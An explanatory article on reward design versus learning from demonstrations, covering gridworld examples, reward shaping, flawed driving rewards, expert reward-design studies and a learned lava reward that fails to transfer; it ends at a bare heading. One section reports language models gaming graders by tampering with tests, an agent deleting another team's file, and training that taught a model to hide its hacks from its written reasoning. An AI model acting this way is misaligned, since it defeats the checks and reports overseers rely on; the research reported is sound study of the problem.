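# Learning from demonstrations versus designing rewards: which guarantees survive when learned rewards and policies are combined

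## Rewards, demonstrations and what safe combination means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Someone must first decide what earns a reward, and for many tasks that is the hard part. Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, instead starts from recordings of someone doing the task. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes imitation as a core component in training today's large robot models, often together with reinforcement learning.

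Engineers rarely train a system for a complicated task all at once. They may train a robot to find its charger, train it separately to stay out of water, and then combine the results. Each result may come with its own guarantee, but whether that guarantee still holds for the combination depends on what the engineers combined and how.

### A robot, some water and a charger

In one example, a robot can move up, down, left or right on a floor of six tiles in two rows of three. The bottom row holds, from left to right, the robot's starting tile, a water tile and a charger. The top row is dry.

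The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states (here the six tiles), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability T(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On this floor every move succeeds, but slipping wheels would change these probabilities. Researchers call them the environment's dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

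Let the move into the charger earn a reward of 1 and end the run, and let every other move earn 0. With γ = 0.9, each further move of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. A policy is a rule that says which move to make on each tile, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total. The Q-function makes it easy to find. Its value Q(s,a) is the total the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the equation that ties these values together:

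Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. From the starting tile, moving right leads through the water and reaches the charger on the second move, so its Q-value is 0.9. Moving up leads along the dry row and reaches the charger on the fourth move, so its Q-value is 0.9³, or 0.729. Because the reward has no term for getting wet, the best policy is to drive through the water, and a robot that always picks the action with the highest Q-value follows that policy.

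### Writing the task down or showing it

The designer can add such a term, and then perhaps another. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a busy motorway. A first reward might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to the neighbouring car's, and −1 for one that does the opposite. This reward ignores the gap between the cars, so it needs further tuning. Gammelli and colleagues add that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways the designer never intended, and that learning by trial and error may be expensive or unsafe on a real robot. Some skills are also easier to show than to write down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

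Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations to copy the policy directly, training the robot's policy to assign high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It is simple and often works well, but the training data cover only the states the demonstrator visited. If every demonstration on the six-tile floor follows the dry row, a robot that slips into the water has no example for that state, and one poor move there can lead to another. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running. In DAgger, a common remedy, the robot runs its own policy, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data.

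Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that explains the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. Ng and Russell (2000) make the classic argument for this extra step in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they call the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A policy must specify an action for every state, while the reward for "reach the charger" is one number on one tile. If someone blocks the dry row or fits the robot with new wheels, the old policy may be useless, but the robot can still work out a new one from the old reward. Arora and Doshi similarly argue that even a small change in how reliably actions work can spoil a policy while leaving the reward valid.

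The argument assumes that the learner has found the right reward, and demonstrations seldom single one out. Ng and Russell showed exactly which rewards fit. Label the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. Then the demonstrated policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, each matrix P holds the transition probabilities for one action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the inequality means that a₁ leads on average to states at least as valuable as a does. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality, since every policy is optimal for it, and so do many other rewards. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are small in magnitude and make the demonstrated action clearly better than the next-best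 action. These preferences are sensible ways to break a tie, but they don't provide evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

### What engineers combine, and how

Training can produce rewards, Q-functions, policies, constraints and specifications. Constraints forbid certain states or actions, or cap some running cost. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as a set of acceptable trajectories of fixed length. A trajectory in the set earns 1 and any other earns 0.

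Two tasks can also be combined in different ways. The robot may have to do both at once (reach the charger and stay dry) or either one (reach this charger or that one). It may have to do one after the other, or keep doing one unless a condition requires it to switch, as when a delivery robot works until its battery runs low and then recharges.

For specifications, these relations have exact definitions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define "A and B" as the smaller of the two scores, min(A, B), which is 1 only if the trajectory satisfies both. "A or B" is the larger, max(A, B). "A triggers B" is max(1 − A, B), which is 1 if A never happens or if B does. Expressing order in time requires additional operators, such as "once", which means that something held at least once in the past, and "since", which means that something has held ever since some other event.

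There is no equally simple rule for combining the other artifacts. Designers usually combine rewards as a weighted sum. They can also add Q-functions, but each Q-function is calculated as if the robot will pursue only that task from then on, so the sum can exceed the total return that any single course of action achieves. Two policies may give different moves on the same tile, so combining them requires a further rule for choosing between those moves.

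### Three guarantees

*Constraint preservation* is the guarantee that a requirement met by one part still holds after combination. Adding rewards together can break this guarantee, as the six-tile floor shows. Suppose a second reward gives the robot −0.1 for entering the water. A robot that maximises this reward alone never gets wet. When the charger reward is added, the route through the water scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 and the dry route scores 0.729, so the robot drives through the water. It stays dry if the penalty is doubled, which lowers the wet route's score to 0.7. It also stays dry if the penalty is unchanged but the discount factor γ is raised to 0.95, because the wet route then scores 0.85 and the dry route 0.857. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object to weighted sums because the resulting behaviour depends on the relative scales of the rewards and on the discount factor. Both rewards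 here are hand-written, so the problem can arise without learning from demonstrations.

A designer who forbids the water tile and maximises the charger reward over the remaining routes gets the dry route, whatever the scale of the reward. But if something blocks the dry row, no permitted route is left. Similarly, when specifications are joined with "and", every trajectory that counts as a success satisfies both parts, but the robot may have little chance of producing one. If two policies each succeed nine times in ten on their own tasks, we know only that each task is feasible separately.

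A *performance bound* guarantees that the result is worse than a stated comparison by at most a stated amount. In a well-known example, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their learned policy performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. The argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent in water or distance from the charger. A policy's value is then w·μ, where w holds the weights and μ the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for any weights w of length at most 1.

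Such a bound applies to the average score, so a policy within 0.01 of the best possible average can still break a rule in one run out of a hundred, provided each breach lowers the score by no more than 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raise this objection to "soft" methods of combining rewards. These methods limit how far the result falls short of optimising both rewards together, but they do not rule out violating a safety requirement in one of the rewards, such as keeping out of lava.

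*Transfer* is the guarantee that an artifact keeps its intended meaning when the environment or its dynamics change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) define it precisely for learned rewards in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the best policy for the learned reward earns at most ε less true reward than the best policy for the true reward.

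*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) weakens the case for learning rewards rather than policies. It proves that, for a wide class of models of how demonstrators behave, no method can guarantee that a learned reward will yield the right policies if the dynamics or the discount factor changes. For example, suppose a robot's move lands on either of two tiles with equal probability. A reward of 1 on each tile has the same average as a reward of 2 on one and 0 on the other, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the dynamics change so that the robot can choose its tile, only the second reward makes one tile better than the other.

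Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a more drastic example with two states, one of which carries the true reward. The demonstrations come from experts in two environments where actions barely affect what happens next. The experts' behaviour is then nearly optimal for the exact negative of the true reward, so a learner could infer that reversed reward. In a third environment, where actions do matter, the reversed reward produces a policy that performs badly. The two training environments satisfy a condition that earlier theory had shown to be sufficient for a learner that knows the experts' policies perfectly. With a finite set of demonstrations, that condition is not sufficient, and the two environments must differ more.

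*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The learner chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration, favouring those that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still in doubt. The worst transfer error across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, and in the paper's experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain however much data is collected. The theory also assumes a reward built from known features and an expert who acts near-optimally in a known way. So Ng and Russell's claim can hold, but it requires demonstrations from suitably varied environments, and a single environment is often not enough.

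### Tasks that depend on the past

Suppose the top-left tile has a drying mat, and a robot that has been in the water must dry off before recharging. Two four-move routes lead to the charger. One goes up, right, right and down, and never touches the water. The other goes right into the water, then up, right and down, and arrives wet. Both end with the same move, from the top-right tile down into the charger. That move should count as a success on the first route and a failure on the second, but a Markovian reward gives it the same number on both. The task depends on history, but the dynamics are still Markovian, since the current tile is enough to predict where each move takes the robot.

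Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a larger version of this task, with lava added, and note that it requires two bits of memory: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. Adding both bits to the state turns the six tiles into 24 states, and an ordinary reward works again. Designers who write rewards by hand routinely add memory to the state in this way.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) explains why the trick fails with demonstrations. Someone still inferring the reward cannot know in advance which past events it depends on. The cautious approach is to store everything, making each state a complete record of the run so far. But with four possible moves, there are 4ⁿ records after n moves, even if no move ever fails. That is about a million after ten moves and more than a trillion after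 twenty. Later methods avoid this growth by storing less, using either a compact encoding of candidate specifications or a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks only the events that matter.

These difficulties led the same group to make a similar criticism in two papers. In the earlier paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote that most methods for learning from demonstrations either give no guarantee that separately learned parts can be combined safely, or restrict how they can be combined. In the later one, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia wrote that most methods lack either a guarantee of safe composition or an explicit treatment of history. On their account, standard inverse reinforcement learning lacks both, since it assumes a Markovian reward and has no principled way to combine the rewards it produces. Soft methods do combine rewards, but only as "both" or "either",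 and without protecting safety requirements. An earlier technique for inferring logical formulas did handle history, but it was slow even on problems with two states and two actions.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose learning specifications, which can only pass or fail a trajectory and so cannot directly express a goal like "run as fast as possible". They reply that one can often recast such a goal as a yes-or-no task. For example, if a runner risks losing at every moment, "win the race" already requires running as fast as possible.

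## Rewards written by hand: driving rewards and expert designers

The main argument for writing a reward by hand is that people can read it. On the six-tile floor, a designer can work out from the numbers that the water penalty is too small, and raise it. Designers can test and change such terms one at a time, and check how a reward scores an event nobody would want to demonstrate, such as a car crash. Demonstrations, by contrast, usually fit many different rewards, and a neural network trained on them has no term labelled "water". Designers also have an exact theorem about what they can add to a reward without changing the best policy.

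### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

A robot that earns a reward only at the charger gets no feedback until it happens to arrive there. To speed up learning, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these can make the wrong behavior optimal. Suppose the robot gets an extra 0.5 for every move that brings it a tile closer to the charger and loses nothing for moving away. Driving straight through the water to the charger scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Shuttling forever between the starting tile and the water earns 0.5 on every second move, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy is never to recharge.

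Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted total of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

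The γΦ(s₁) from the first move cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on along the trajectory. If the run ends in a state with zero potential, the final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero. If the run never ends, that term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot started but not on what it did. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

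On the six-tile floor, let each tile's potential be −0.5 times its distance from the charger. The starting tile then has a potential of −1, the water −0.5 and the charger 0. Moving from the starting tile into the water adds 0.55 and moving back subtracts 0.4, so shuttling between them forever now earns a discounted total of 1, up from 0 without shaping. The wet route's score rises from 0.9 to 1.9 and the dry route's from 0.729 to 1.729, so shaping adds exactly 1 to all three scores.

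Ng and colleagues also proved that other changes to the reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The only exceptions are adding a difference in potential and rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor. They traced several well-known shaping bugs to additions that were not differences in potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

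The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the guarantee still holds when the dynamics change. But it requires the γ in the formula to match the γ used in training. If training cuts runs off midway, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the robot stopped.

A more basic limit is that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward even when that policy is bad. With the potentials above, the robot still drives through the water. A penalty large enough to make the robot avoid it changes the best policy, so the penalty cannot be a shaping term. The designer has to put it in the task's own reward and find its size by other means.

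### Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked

To see how researchers use this freedom, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the others is a warning.

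The first check is for unsafe shaping. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping terms, such as those for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 came from papers studied in detail, and none of those papers separated the shaping terms from the task's own reward or discussed any guarantee that the terms were safe, although the 1999 theorem was about two decades old.

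For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would agree that the parked car is better. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash loses 40. Crashing halfway then scores 50 − 40 = 10, while staying parked scores 0.

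Raising the crash penalty to 150 fixes the order, since the crash now scores −100. The third check asks how much risk the reward still tolerates. If a proportion p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, driving and staying parked score the same when

100p − 100(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 0.5, so this reward favours driving as long as successful trips outnumber crashes. To require 10,000 successful trips per crash, the designer would need a penalty of about a million points.

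Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards and converted the results into kilometres per crash. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion.

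One defence of a lenient crash penalty is that it helps a car learn. If a car that still drives badly loses a million points per crash, it may learn never to move, because staying still scores better than driving at its current skill level. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. Researchers could instead start from a reasonably competent policy, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

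The fourth check is whether trained cars exploit loopholes in their reward. The reviewers found no blatant cases, perhaps because designers had already noticed and removed them, but one racing car sacrificed speed to stay in the middle of the track because its reward encouraged this. The four warning signs are outcomes missing from the reward, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the learning problem. Only one of the ten papers described its problem fully. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably.

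This review provides evidence both for and against readable rewards. Anyone with the formula could have found the crash problem with a few lines of arithmetic, yet the papers were published with it. Some of the other checks are harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also concluded that checking by hand whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

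### Experts with four numbers to choose

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts write rewards for a task much simpler than driving. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

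The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and 17 of them were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. A correct reward, 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, was available from the start. Every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants still added shaping.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy for the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 experts (53%) had failed to encode the task, even though they knew the food and water could move.

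One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. Each number is a plausible rating of how good that situation is. But because rewards accumulate, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 on almost every step and never eating. Most of the experts (83%) rated situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

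Many of the experts also overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them to one learning set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted an expert as overfitting if a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of these algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted by this measure. One expert discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over the course of training and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The test did not account for the algorithm and settings each expert had picked, so some submitted rewards may have worked well in the set-up they were written for.

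In a larger experiment without human participants, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with the same learning algorithm and different discount factors. The rankings of the rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means an identical order. Changing the algorithm could matter as much. One reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. These results come from a single gridworld, and the scores reflect both how fast an agent learns and how well it finally behaves. Still, a designer who judges a reward by training an agent on it is testing the reward and the training set-up together. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

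### Treating a written reward as evidence

If experts' rewards work where they were tested and fail elsewhere, a robot might do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, but nothing about how those rewards perform in other environments.

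Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward, M̃ the environment it was written for, and w a guess at the weights the designer really wanted. A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ collects certain expected feature totals, φ̃, such as time spent on grass. The true value of that behaviour under the guess w is w·φ̃. The model then says that

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each guess:

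P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of the guess before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the method approximates it. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in M̃, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

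In the paper's main example, a designer tests a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and forgets that lava exists. Since the test maps contain no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore no evidence about what that weight should be. Because the robot is uncertain about it, it samples plausible rewards and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

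In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The advantage held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each tile only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the tiles into the three known terrains. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The first robot's inference became harder because it had to use the classifier's output, a non-linear transformation of the original numbers.

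These results are experimental, and there is no proof that the method keeps the robot safe. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable. The method also requires the true reward to be close to one of the robot's candidate rewards, and the experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) removes the restriction to weighted sums and requires only a set of candidate rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible.

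Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many experts wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But most of the experts shared a habit of rating each situation separately, which points to a weakness in the method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers' errors are random, though they acknowledge that real errors may be systematic.

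### One reward for each environment

The same idea gives designers a way to combine several hand-written rewards. Usually a designer looks for one reward that works in every test environment, and fixing the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Each reward θ̃ᵢ, written for environment M̃ᵢ, then counts as independent evidence about the true reward θ:

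P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃_N, M̃₁, …, M̃_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃_N | θ, M̃_N)

The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution. The method uses only the path each written reward produces in its own environment, so a designer can use weights of 1 and 2 in one room and 10 and 20 in the next without giving the second room more influence. This avoids one of the problems with adding rewards directly.

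Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a gridworld and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. They set the reward weights with sliders, once for all environments together and once for each separately. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret by 69.8%, where regret is the true reward lost in new environments by planning with the inferred reward. Separate design still led to lower regret when the same kind of Bayesian inference was applied to the joint reward, so the benefit did not come from the inference alone.

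The advantage of separate design depended on how well the problem could be divided. In a further gridworld study with five types of terrain, separate design worked best when each map contained three or four. The two approaches did about equally well with two types per map, where the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, where each map was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

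The experimenters showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to find weights that reproduced it. A real designer must also decide what good behaviour looks like. Even if every separate reward worked perfectly in its own room, the combined reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one. The robot still maximises a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in other terms can outweigh keeping its distance from a person's head.

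### AI models that game their graders

Developers also train language models with hand-written graders, such as programs that run a model's code and count how many tests it passes. A model can earn a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) attributed it to errors in specifying the task rather than flaws in the learning algorithm.

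Theory suggests that gaps between the written reward and the true one are hard to avoid. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues that if the two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy raises the written reward while lowering the true one. The result does not apply to potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem shows that such policy changes exist, but not how often training will find them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour.

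Test results from December 2026 show that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, gamed the task in 0.8% of tests, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Developers can evidently make reward hacking rare on tests like these, but a low rate does not mean that the graders are sound.

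Training can also teach a model to hide its hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) of a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning the model writes before answering. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had made the model mention its hacks less.

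*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a similar side effect with a different cause. The researchers trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With that penalty, a model learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

Researchers disagree about how much other misbehaviour reward hacking causes. In the same experiments, hacking led to severe misbehaviour on some other tests, but not consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found almost no misbehaviour beyond the hacking itself.

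### What hand design guarantees

The shaping theorem gives the firmest guarantee. If a designer adds differences in potential to a reward, any policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original, whatever the dynamics. A designer can also guarantee a particular requirement by calculation when there are few enough routes to compare, but that guarantee holds only for the combination of rewards and penalties used in the calculation. On the six-tile floor, a water penalty of 0.2 keeps the robot dry, but if someone doubles the reward for reaching the charger, the robot drives through the water again even though the penalty is unchanged.

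A written reward can therefore penalize breaking a constraint without ensuring that the constraint holds. It may also fail in a new environment even though its text stays the same. Moving the food and water broke 11 of the 25 expert rewards that had worked in the easier layout. Inverse reward design makes a robot more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings, and separate design lowers the average error, but neither guarantees that the robot will do what the designer intended.

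## A learned reward that sends a robot into lava

Learning a reward from demonstrations is meant to spare the designer from guessing how large a penalty to set. People show the robot how to reach a charger without touching lava, and an algorithm infers reward values for the charger and the lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld. The learned reward kept the robot out of the lava until they removed one charger. After that, the best path under the same reward ran through the lava.

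### The grid and the failure

The robot moves north, south, east or west over a floor of coloured tiles. Red tiles are lava, yellow are chargers, blue are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. The full task is to reach any charger without touching lava and, after stepping in water, to visit a drying tile before recharging. A human operator gives five demonstrations.

To test reward learning, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles, leaving only the task "recharge and avoid lava", which a Markovian reward can express. They ran a standard algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, on the demonstrations. The algorithm described each state by three yes-or-no features: whether the tile is lava, whether it is a charger, and whether the robot is wet.

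With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximises the learned reward avoids the lava and recharges. The researchers then removed the charger in the top left corner without changing the reward or the discount factor. A safe route to another charger still existed, but a path through the lava now had the highest total discounted reward.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and many policies can match the demonstrators' average feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a rule for choosing among them.

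The algorithm adds up the features along each demonstrated path, such as lava tiles and chargers, and averages these totals over all the demonstrations to get f̃. It assumes that a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ has reward θ·f_ζ, where θ is the vector of unknown weights.

Next it needs a model of how demonstrators choose paths. Many probability distributions over paths have the average totals f̃. The algorithm picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the totals allow. If every move succeeds, that distribution has the form

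P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Earlier models applied a similar formula to each action separately. With three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road, such a model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. When moves can fail, the formula is only an approximation, which assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave.

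Finally, the algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope to follow is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

which is the demonstrators' average totals minus the model's. If the model enters lava more often than the demonstrators do, the algorithm lowers the weight on lava and compares again. Listing every path would take too long, so it works backwards from the end of the run to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

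A robot has two routes to a charger, identical except that one crosses lava. Nine of ten demonstrators avoid the lava. With all weights at zero, half of the model's runs cross the lava, so the slope for lava is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The lava weight then falls to about −2.2, where one in ten of the model's runs crosses the lava.

The same example shows that demonstrations may reveal little about the reward. Both routes reach the charger, so the slope for the charger is always 1 − 1 = 0, and the algorithm leaves the charger's weight at its starting value. If all ten demonstrators avoid the lava, the slope for lava is negative at every finite weight, so the weight keeps falling until training stops or a term that favors small weights halts it. The final lava penalty therefore depends on the algorithm's settings as well as on the demonstrators.

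When the totals do match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the learned policy earns as much as the demonstrators. But the guarantee covers only the randomised policy defined by the formula, in the environment where the demonstrations took place. It doesn't cover a robot that always takes the single path with the highest discounted total, even if every charger is still in place, because that robot is following a different policy.

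The method can work well outside its training data, as it did in predicting taxi routes, where a mistake does much less harm than steering a robot into lava. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and modelled the city's roads as more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The model used the same weights for every destination.

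### Why a longer detour changes the choice

This example reproduces the failure with invented numbers. A charger is worth 10 and a lava tile −2. Each reward is multiplied by 0.69 for every move taken to reach its tile, so a reward reached on the third move is multiplied by 0.69³. One route enters lava on the first move and reaches a charger on the third. In the original grid, the alternative is a safe four-move route to the charger in the corner. Without that charger, the shortest safe route takes eight moves.

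- Through the lava: −2 × 0.69 + 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 1.91
- Four-step detour: 10 × 0.69⁴ ≈ 2.27
- Eight-step detour: 10 × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.51

The robot takes a four-step detour to avoid the lava, but enters the lava when the detour is eight steps long. The reward is the same in both cases, but its penalty for entering lava is smaller than the total penalty for the longer detour.

With these numbers, any lava penalty above 1.48 produces the safe route in the original grid, but the changed grid requires a penalty above 4.02. A learner that has seen only the original grid could learn any value between the two, match the demonstrations perfectly and still fail when the charger disappears. A penalty above 6.9, which nothing in the original grid requires, would keep the robot out of lava wherever a safe route exists, because even a charger right behind the lava is worth only 0.69 × 10 from the lava tile.

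A designer who wrote −2 by hand would get the same behaviour, so learning did not create the problem. But learning the reward removed a step in which someone might have asked whether −2 was enough.

The discount factor of 0.69 makes the failure easier to produce. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers commonly set the factor close to 1. At 0.96, the lava route in the invented example scores 6.93 and the eight-step detour scores 7.21, so the robot stays safe. If the detour takes ten steps, it scores only 6.65 and the robot enters the lava again. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discount factors would fix their example, but they object that tuning the factor by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. Their result covers one grid and one learned reward, so it proves that the failure can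 happen but doesn't show how often it does.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

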